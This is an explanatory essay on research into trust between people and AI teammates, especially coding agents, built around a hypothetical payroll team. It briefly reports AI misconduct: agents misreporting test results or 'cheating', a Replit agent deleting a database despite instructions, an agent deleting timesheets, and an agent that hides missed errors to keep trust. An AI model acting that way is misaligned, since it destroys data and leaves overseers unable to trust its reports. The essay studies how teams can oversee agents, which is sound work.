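In *Would you trust an AI team member?*, Georganta and Ulfert tested whether having an AI in a team changes how much people trust the team as a whole. Students at a German university worked in 247 pairs, with one playing a designer and the other a software developer. Each pair had to agree on the features of a fitness app by text chat. In about half the pairs, the researchers told both students that the developer was an AI, although a student always played the part. A second experiment added a marketing expert to make 106 teams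 of three, some at a Dutch university.

| Average trust, from 1 to 5 | "AI" developer | Human developer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs: cognitive trust in the developer | 3.95 | 4.25 |
| Pairs: emotional trust in the developer | 3.40 | 3.51 |
| Pairs: trust in the team | 3.80 | 4.00 |
| Trios: cognitive trust in the developer | 3.93 | 3.95 |
| Trios: emotional trust in the developer | 3.21 | 3.44 |

Only the gap in the first row was statistically significant. Trust in the team as a whole didn't differ significantly in the trios either. The researchers suggest that people may find it harder to identify with a team when their only teammate is an AI. People in pairs did identify less with the team if they thought their partner was an AI, but there was no difference in trios.

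This is weak evidence that a third member protects trust. The researchers did not compare pairs and trios within one experiment, and the second experiment had fewer than half as many teams, so it could more easily have missed a real difference. The gap in emotional trust was larger in the trios. The results for pairs also differ from those for Dawn, the imaginary newcomer in Georganta and Ulfert's other study. In that study, people felt less emotional trust in the AI but about the same cognitive trust.

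Using students to play the AI raises another problem. Students who played it trusted their partners less than those who played a human developer did (3.57 against 3.85), though they knew no AI was involved. Perhaps playing a machine made them more distant, and their partners reacted to that. But the researchers trained every developer, "AI" or human, to stick to facts and avoid emotion, which may have made the humans seem more like machines.

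In the trios, people who trusted their individual teammates more also trusted the team more, whether or not it included an AI. So if an agent's errors lower Maya's trust in it, they could lower her trust in the team too. The experiments couldn't test this directly, because the "AI" had no track record and made no typical AI errors.

### Failures that stay with the machine

Musaffar and colleagues had 25 teams of three students play 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant set up to mislead them in later rounds. In each round, the players discussed everyone's answers, including the assistant's, and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they trusted. The team scored when the points went to a correct answer, and the players then learned which answer was right.

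As the assistant's failures mounted, players gave its answers less weight, but they weighed the answers of the best and worst human players about the same as before. Musaffar and colleagues suggest that players may have expected too much of the assistant at first because they were used to ChatGPT, or may have lost a lot of trust when it got an easy question wrong.

In the 2023 experiment by Schelble and colleagues, an AI teammate's unethical actions were also mostly unrelated to how much people trusted their human teammate. But no human teammate in either experiment had chosen the AI or approved its work. Tom's colleagues may well trust him less if he recommended the agent that deleted the timesheets.

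Distrust may spread more easily from one machine to another. The psychology news site PsyPost describes a "pull-down effect", in which one unreliable drone in a swarm lowers people's trust in all the others. If one of the agents on Maya's team fails, distrusting the rest can be reasonable when they are all built on the same model, since they may share the fault. It could be a serious mistake if they use different models, because some models cheat far less than others.

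### A voice that teams didn't trust

People can distrust an AI and still let it shape their conversations. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) asked 20 teams of three or four people to solve a puzzle by video call. An AI "Puzzle Master" interrupted them at fixed intervals with recorded messages. Half the teams heard useful hints, and the rest heard misleading or irrelevant ones. Some teams heard a human-sounding voice and others a robotic one.

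After the voice used a word for one of the puzzle's main features, teams' use of that word rose by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was 15 points when the voice was helpful and sounded human, and roughly zero when it was unhelpful and robotic. Teams with an unhelpful voice still picked up its words for minor details. Teams were also more likely to discuss whatever the voice had just mentioned. They did this even though they generally didn't trust the voice, and 77% of participants didn't consider it part of the team.

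The voice also seemed to affect how united the teams were, which the researchers measured by counting pronouns such as "we". Teams with an unhelpful, human-sounding voice rarely said "we". Teams with an unhelpful, robotic voice seemed the most united, perhaps because they could easily treat the voice as an outsider. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on vocabulary. Only five teams heard each version of the voice, so one talkative team could have made a large difference, and no team worked without a voice for comparison.

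An AI can also influence people's language after they stop talking to it. In another experiment by Riedl and colleagues, 97 people answered customer complaints using a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had instructed to be either warm or formal. When participants later discussed the task with an interviewer, without the chatbot, each remark contained an average of 3.00 words that their own version had used, slightly more than the 2.79 expected for the other version.

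These experiments didn't test whether an AI's vocabulary leads teams to make worse decisions, but it plausibly could. Suppose the agent calls a change to the overtime rule a "rounding cleanup". Even if Maya's team distrusts the agent enough to check its arithmetic, they may spend a meeting discussing rounding and never ask whether the agent should have changed the overtime rule.

### A slower partner

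A machine's failures can also make people less dependable when they work with it. In *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues, 2023), 54 people each played two games in which they moved boxes out of a house with a virtual robot. Some boxes were too heavy for either to carry alone. For half the participants, the robot broke some boxes in the second game and delivered others to the wrong place.

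| Average in game one, then game two | Robot kept working well | Robot failed in game two |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot, from 1 to 5 | 4.15, then 4.02 | 4.15, then 1.44 |
| Participants' rating of their own trustworthiness towards the robot | 48, then 59 | 46, then 31 |
| Seconds taken to respond when the robot asked for help | 12, then 7 | 15, then 30 |

People who worked with the failing robot took twice as long to help it and said that it had less reason to rely on them. But they didn't ask it for help significantly less often or carry significantly fewer boxes with it. Their slower responses may have been sensible, since the robot was likely to drop a box they helped it carry.

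The experiment had only one person and one simulated robot at a time, but the same reaction could have wider effects in a team. If Maya is annoyed with the agent after a bad week, she may answer its questions about overtime rules late or carelessly. The agent will then probably make more mistakes, and colleagues who see them may blame the agent even though Maya is partly responsible.

### Two reviewers

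Two reviewers can catch fewer of an agent's errors than one careful reviewer if each skims because the other is also reviewing. If Maya and Tom each catch 80% of the errors, and whether one catches an error doesn't affect the other's chances, together they catch 96%. But if they skim and each catches only 40%, together they catch 64%.

Even 64% may be too optimistic, because the two reviewers could miss the same errors. This is especially likely if both read the agent's explanation before looking at the code and find it convincing. Tom's approval could also lead Maya to read less closely, even though she can't tell from it how closely he read.

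This calculation is hypothetical and doesn't measure how teams behave, but it does mean that the number of people who approved a change is a poor guide to how thoroughly anyone checked it.

### What using AI does to a colleague's reputation

Several experiments have found that people think less of colleagues who use AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) found in four experiments with 4,439 participants that people who used AI at work correctly expected others to see them as less competent and motivated. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), a poster by the same researchers, reports that people judged employees who got help from AI as lazier than those who got help from another source, so needing help doesn't fully explain the penalty. In a hiring task, participants who didn't use AI themselves were less likely to hire people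 who did.

Judgments of people who use AI can be unfair. In an experiment described in *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers rated an engineer's competence 9% lower on average if they believed the engineer had used AI, although the code was identical. The penalty was larger for women and older workers.

How people judge AI use also depends on the task. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research in which people were much less critical of using AI for practical tasks such as writing code than for social ones. This is consistent with the result for engineers, because people can be less critical of using AI for code and still penalize it.

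People also tend to trust someone less when that person admits to using AI. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes this effect in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Schilke and Reimann, who ran the experiments, found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use. Disclosure still reduced trust among people who liked technology or thought AI was accurate, but by less.

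Schilke and Reimann tested why disclosure has this effect in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026). Participants who read that someone had used AI considered the person less committed and less authentic, and their way of working less typical, none of which is directly about whether the work is correct.

This gives people a reason to hide their use of AI. If being found out reduces trust twice as much as disclosing does, someone who cares only about being trusted does better by staying silent whenever the chance of being found out is below 50%. The team then loses information. If Tom hides that an agent wrote his code, his teammates can't connect its errors to the agent, and Maya won't hear about failures that should affect her own trust in the agent.

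The experiments compared people who used AI with people who didn't, so they don't show how much more trust someone loses by using it carelessly. Colleagues have reason to care how carefully someone uses it. If Maya uses a 98% reliable agent and catches 80% of its errors, 0.4% of the tasks she passes on contain an error. If she catches only 13.6%, like the testers who saw a planted command, the figure is 1.7%. A note that "AI helped with this" would be true in both cases, so it wouldn't show her colleagues how carefully she checks.

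Some other claims about AI and trust between colleagues are based on opinion. *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour* cites a survey in which employees named seeming lazy as one of their main concerns about using AI. The survey shows only that people expect to be judged, but the experiments by Reif and colleagues show that they are. Seth and Edmondson (2026) argue in *How to Foster Psychological Safety When AI Erodes Trust on Your Team* that AI errors create "trust ambiguity", which makes people doubt both the AI and their own judgment. This is plausible, and fits the participant who thought a robot's misplaced puzzle piece was their own mistake, but the article gives expert advice to managers and doesn't measure the effect.

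The penalty may also shrink as more people use AI, but according to an article from the University of Arizona, it is unclear whether this will happen. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that using AI reveals less about a person once it is standard practice, and finds that people also react to how well a colleague performs with it. In a team like Maya's, where everyone uses the same agent, just using it can hardly make anyone stand out.

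### Who gets the blame

When a faulty fix reaches the payroll, Maya's colleagues can blame the agent that wrote it or Maya, who approved it. Centeio Jorge and colleagues cite older research in which people tended to blame automation for bad outcomes and were reluctant to credit it for good ones. Kargarnovin and colleagues mention studies in which people showed bias when blaming AI teammates for losing a game. But in the 2026 experiment on technicians who worked with AI, a failure lowered people's opinion of the technician and didn't significantly change their trust in the AI.

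One possible explanation is that people who work with a machine want to protect their own reputations, while outsiders hold the human responsible. If so, Maya would tend to blame the agent for the faulty fix, and her colleagues to blame her. This is only a guess, and none of this research was about coding agents.

Whom Maya's colleagues blame affects what they do next. The agent made an error and Maya failed to catch it, so the incident is evidence about both of them. Colleagues who blame only Maya may go on trusting the agent too much in their own work, while those who blame only the agent may keep relying on her reviews without asking how carefully she does them.

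## Ways to bring trust into line with reliability

After the faulty fix, Maya's team can bring their trust in the agent closer to its reliability by finding out more about where it fails, choosing better moments to check its work, or limiting the damage its mistakes can do. Deciding to trust it less across the board may not help, because some of them may already trust it too little, and others may trust it too much with only a few kinds of work.

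### A record for each kind of task

The most direct method is to measure. Suppose the team picks 200 of the agent's finished tasks at random, checks them and sorts the results by type:

| Type of task | Tasks checked | Errors found | Error rates that fit this result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding fixes | 100 | 0 | 0% to 3.6% |
| Overtime rules | 60 | 3 | 1.0% to 13.9% |
| Database changes | 40 | 1 | 0.1% to 13.2% |

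The agent's overall error rate is 2%, but its rate on overtime rules is 5%, so a $5 check there is worth about $20 under the earlier assumptions. The agent made no detected errors in 100 rounding fixes, but this doesn't show that its error rate on them is below 1.25%, the rate below which a check costs more than it saves.

The team has to check a random sample of tasks, because the errors people notice without checking are mostly the obvious ones. The checks needed for the record cost $1,000. If they find only 80% of errors, the real error rates are somewhat higher than the recorded ones.

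### What an agent's confidence is worth

An agent could also state how sure it is of each piece of work. Rabanser and colleagues judge such statements partly by calibration, meaning that work the agent is 80% sure of turns out right 80% of the time. They also measure discrimination, or how often the agent reports higher confidence for a success than for a failure. An agent that is right 98% of the time and always reports 98% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help Maya decide what to check.

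Suppose another agent is equally reliable overall, but reports 99.5% confidence on 90 of every 100 tasks and 84.5% on the other ten, and both figures are accurate. After paying for the checks, she saves $570 by checking only the ten doubtful tasks and $300 by checking all 100. But she shouldn't assume her agent is this good at judging its own work. Rabanser and colleagues single out predictability as in urgent need of research, so she should first compare the agent's confidence with the team's record.

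### Explanations for right and wrong answers

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations help people notice when an AI's reasoning is wrong. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a US law school entrance test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review.

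People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but explaining the AI's answers did not significantly improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Explanations looked more useful in earlier studies because the AIs in those studies were much more accurate than people. In one study on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and about 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

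Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the alternative answer whenever the AI was unsure. This didn't significantly improve accuracy either, though there were signs that it moved people's agreement with the AI in the right direction.

Felder and colleagues cite newer research on language models in which explanations again made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, but showing sources could improve calibration. This is probably because people can open a source and find that it doesn't support the answer. A link to the company's overtime policy or the full test output would therefore help Maya more than another paragraph about why the fix works.

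### Deciding before looking

People may also rely too much on an AI because they see its answer before thinking about the question. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, some of which were wrong.

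In one study, some participants saw an AI's suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. These obstacles reduced over-reliance, but people still followed some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. The obstacles helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than they helped people who don't.

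People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, finding them harder to use and trusting them less. A company that chooses its tools by user satisfaction could therefore reject the ones that best reduce over-reliance.

Deciding first is harder with a coding agent, because Maya would have to write the fix herself. She could instead do less work by calculating the correct pay for three employees before she opens the agent's report. She could then compare the new code's output with answers the agent couldn't have influenced.

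### Prompts at the right moment

Obstacles are less annoying if they appear only when someone seems to be trusting too much. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, Okamura and Yamada (2020) describe a system that monitors how people rely on automation and prompts them to reconsider when their reliance seems inappropriate. They tested four kinds of prompt with 116 people who used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes. The drone's automatic inspection could become more or less reliable with the weather. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes a similar framework that responded to both over-trust and under-trust and improved trust and team performance.

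A system can detect over-trust only if it can estimate how well the automation is performing. Bad weather is a useful sign that a drone's automation may perform poorly, but there may be no equally clear sign that a coding agent has misunderstood an overtime rule. A tool could detect that Maya had approved 30 requests in a minute, but if all 30 were harmless, she was right not to spend longer on them.

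In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted an agent to stop and ask before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to ask when instructions were ambiguous. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones.

Shukla and colleagues built Hedwig, a coding agent that uses a developer's earlier decisions to learn when to ask for approval. If the developer keeps approving changes to one file, Hedwig asks about that file less often, while refusals make it ask more. The developer can also set fixed rules, such as never changing the live configuration. The surrounding software enforces these rules regardless of the model's output.

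To test Hedwig, the researchers gave it an invented history of decisions by either a cautious or a permissive developer, then two small programming tasks with 11 file changes in total. They compared it with Claude Code, which received each developer's preferences as written instructions. Another AI model judged which changes the developer would have wanted to see.

| Invented developer | Changes the developer would want to see | Hedwig's check-ins | Claude Code's check-ins |
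|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 6, including all 4 | 2, both wanted |
| Permissive | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Hedwig interrupted more than necessary but missed nothing the cautious developer would have wanted to see. Claude Code failed to ask about two changes despite instructions to do so. The evidence is weak because the researchers ran each version once and no real developers took part.

A bigger concern is that Hedwig could interpret inattention as trust. In this test, it treated an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that the developer preferred fewer check-ins. If Maya approves requests out of habit, as most of Anthropic's testers seemed to, Hedwig could give her even fewer chances to catch an error. It also records how carefully developers review changes and whether tests pass, which should help. Evidence of what happened after each approval, such as whether someone later had to reverse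 the change, would be a better guide.

### Reviewing the plan

A team can also review an agent's plan before the agent acts. Felder and colleagues interviewed developers who often skimmed their agents' plans, then built Waypoint, a tool that makes plans easier to question. It marks the assumptions in a plan and the evidence for each, lists the main decisions and the rejected alternatives, and provides tests for each stage. Developers can comment on any part and send the plan back.

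Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen, one with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary planning mode of Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. The agents then carried out all 32 plans without human help.

| Result | Ordinary planning | Waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent on review and revision | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Requests for tests or other evidence | 6 | 20 |
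| Corrections or additions to what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
| Trust in the planning tool, from 1 to 5 | 3.25 | 3.81 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan, from 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Developers' requests that the agent followed, among those the researchers could assess | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

Almost all of the developers said Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do, but they did no better on a three-question quiz about the plan and the code. A merely persuasive explanation might have the same effect, raising trust without measurably improving understanding. However, such a short quiz with 16 people could easily miss a real improvement.

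The agents followed more of the developers' requests with Waypoint, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. But the developers gave their ratings before the agents wrote any code, and the requests differed between the two tools. All 32 finished features passed the researchers' functional tests, as did 16 more that agents built without a plan, so the study couldn't show whether developers were better at telling good plans from bad ones. The tests weren't very demanding, since one feature passed even though the agent had left out the planned web and mobile parts.

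Waypoint's extra ten minutes would cost about $16 of Maya's time at $100 an hour, although she could do something else while the agent revised its plan. That is twice what a good check of an ordinary task is worth, but it could be well worth paying for a change that affects everyone's pay. The developers seem to have agreed, since 14 of the 16 said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes.

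### Making mistakes cheaper

A team can also reduce how much it needs to trust an agent. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and analysed 175 answers. Two-thirds asked for more reliable agents, and 59% asked for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible. A bounded agent can use only certain files and tools, an observable one shows what it is doing and why, and a reversible one makes changes that people can undo.

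A check is worthwhile when *d* × (1 − *r*) × *L* > *c*, and these qualities affect different parts of that rule. Limits and undo buttons lower *L*, the loss from a missed error. A clear log of the agent's actions makes errors easier to find, which raises *d* or lowers *c*.

Suppose a faulty change normally costs $500 to fix, but the agent works on a copy of the data, so restoring the original costs only $50. If the agent is 98% reliable, a check that finds 80% of errors then saves an average of $0.80 per change instead of $8. Maya can sensibly skip a $5 check without trusting the agent any more than before.

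With a smaller loss, she also needs much less evidence before she stops checking. The last column below extends the earlier estimate of 239 error-free tasks in a row to other losses.

| Loss from a missed error | Error rate at which a $5 check breaks even | Error-free tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 1 in 800 | 2,396 |
| $500 | 1 in 80 | 239 |
| $50 | 1 in 8 | 23 |

At one task a day, cutting the loss from $500 to $50 shortens the wait from most of a working year to about a month. Yet reversibility was the least common of these requests, appearing in 19% of answers, compared with 35% for observability and 34% for limits.

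An undo button helps only if somebody notices the error in time. Restoring a table is easy the same afternoon but much harder after six months of wrong payslips. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending employees' bank details to an outside service, so the team should prevent the agent from taking them.

A written instruction is a weak limit on an agent, as Replit's deleted database showed. If Maya's agent has no password for the live database, it matters much less whether the agent follows instructions. But tight limits also block useful work and can lead to more approval requests.

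### Calibration over months

Most tests of these methods last about an hour, but Maya and her agent could work together for years. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (De Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) proposes a theory of how trust develops over long periods. It draws partly on research into couples, which found that the balance of positive and negative behaviour over time helped predict how relationships turned out.

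De Visser and colleagues' central idea is relationship equity, a store of goodwill that grows with each positive act and shrinks with each negative one. A team with plenty of goodwill can get through a failure without much damage, but even a small failure can harm a team with little. The researchers expect teammates with little goodwill to rely more on formal agreements, such as a rule that one must ask the other before starting the next task.

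Another proposal is for robots to predict when they are about to disappoint someone and lower that person's expectations in advance. If a robot fails without having given a warning, it should try to repair trust, for example by apologising or explaining the failure. But a robot that keeps giving needless warnings may lose trust it deserves.

A robot can deliberately lower trust that is too high, which de Visser and colleagues call trust dampening. It might do this after a lucky guess, or after a mistake that nobody noticed. Maya's agent would do this by telling her about an error she had missed in last week's overtime fix, whereas an agent that tried only to maximise her trust would not mention it.

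The theory is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it. Goodwill is also a doubtful reason to relax formal rules with an AI agent, because people may come to like an agent for its friendly messages, which are no guide to how often its code is wrong. Maya needs a backup of the payroll database even if she gets on well with the agent.

### Enough trust for the task

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) argue that search-and-rescue teams should keep trust in their robots "good enough" for the task at hand, an approach they call trust satisficing. If trust is too low for a task, the team can try to raise it, or a person can take more control of the robot so that the task requires less trust. If the robot's abilities no longer match the task, the team should lower its trust in the robot.

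One suggestion is to agree in advance on when control should pass between people and the machine. A slow robot mapping an empty building might work alone, while an unreliable drone near civilians would need close human control. Similarly, Maya's team could let the agent edit test code freely, require approval for changes to overtime rules, and have people handle the monthly payment run.

This makes low trust less of a problem, since nobody has to talk Maya into trusting an agent she has good reason to doubt. However, people can trust an agent enough to get a job done without the agent deserving that trust. Webb and Hunt propose monitoring trust during a mission through signs such as how often people delegate tasks to a robot or override it. If trust falls, the robot could then try to repair it. But if trust has fallen because the robot has become less reliable, restoring that trust would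 be a mistake. Their framework, which they don't test in the paper, therefore needs to measure reliability as well as trust.

### When a new model takes over

The agent's maker might replace the language model behind it and announce that the agent now makes fewer errors. The agent would keep its name, account and place in the team. This change could make the results of Maya's team worse, even though she might expect it to help.

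*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) reports experiments in which people worked for 150 rounds with an AI simpler than an agent. Halfway through, the researchers updated the AI, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. Teams did better if the update was compatible with what people had learned about the AI, but worse if it introduced errors where the old version had been right, even though the AI had become more accurate.

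Maya could have the same problem. Suppose the old model made two errors in every 100 tasks, both in the ten tasks on holiday pay, and she learned to check only those. The new model makes one error in every 100 tasks, but it is in ordinary overtime, which she doesn't check.

| Cost per 100 tasks if she checks only holiday pay | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Ten checks at $5 | $50 | $50 |
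| Average loss from missed errors | $200 | $500 |
| Total | $250 | $550 |

The error rate has halved, but her costs have more than doubled because her checks are now in the wrong place.

Developers of AI systems can reduce this problem by penalising new mistakes more heavily during training. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) notes that this involves a trade-off with accuracy and tries to improve it by tailoring updates to each user. Maya can't retrain a commercial model, but her team can work out how much of what it knows still applies:

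| What the team knows | Does it still count? |
|---|---|
| What a missed error or a check costs | Yes |
| Access limits, backups and automatic tests | Yes, if they don't depend on the model's cooperation |
| Notes written to prevent the old model's mistakes | Perhaps, but the new model may follow them differently |
| How many errors Maya's checks catch | Partly, since she has practised finding the old model's errors |
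| Success rates and weak spots by type of task | Only as a rough first guess |
| Whether the agent's reports are true | Very little, since even models from one maker can differ widely in how often they cheat |

Giving the old model's record full weight could hide serious problems in the new one. Suppose the old record contains 39 successes and one failure, and the new model gets only eight of its first ten tasks right. In the Beta model, with failures counting three times as much as successes, Maya's trust would still be 0.83 if she gave the old record full weight. If she gave each old task a tenth of the weight, it would be 0.64. The right discount depends on how similar the old and new models are, which she can find out only by testing.

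A team can start with old tasks whose correct results it already knows. If the old model is still available, the team can run both the old and new models on these tasks and look for any that only the old model gets right. Those tasks show where the team's habits have become dangerous, which an overall score would hide. The team can also draw further tests from Rabanser and colleagues' measures, such as repeating each task several times, rewording the instructions, making a tool fail halfway through, and checking whether the agent keeps to its rules.

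The team should also test the agent's honesty again. It could set tasks in which some tests can't pass and check whether the agent admits it. If the new model misreports 10% of these results, the team has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one misreport in 29 attempts.

Until those results are in, the team should withdraw any standing permissions the old model earned. Otherwise, a tool such as Hedwig, which saves what it learns about each project, could let the new model skip check-ins because Maya approved the old model's work.
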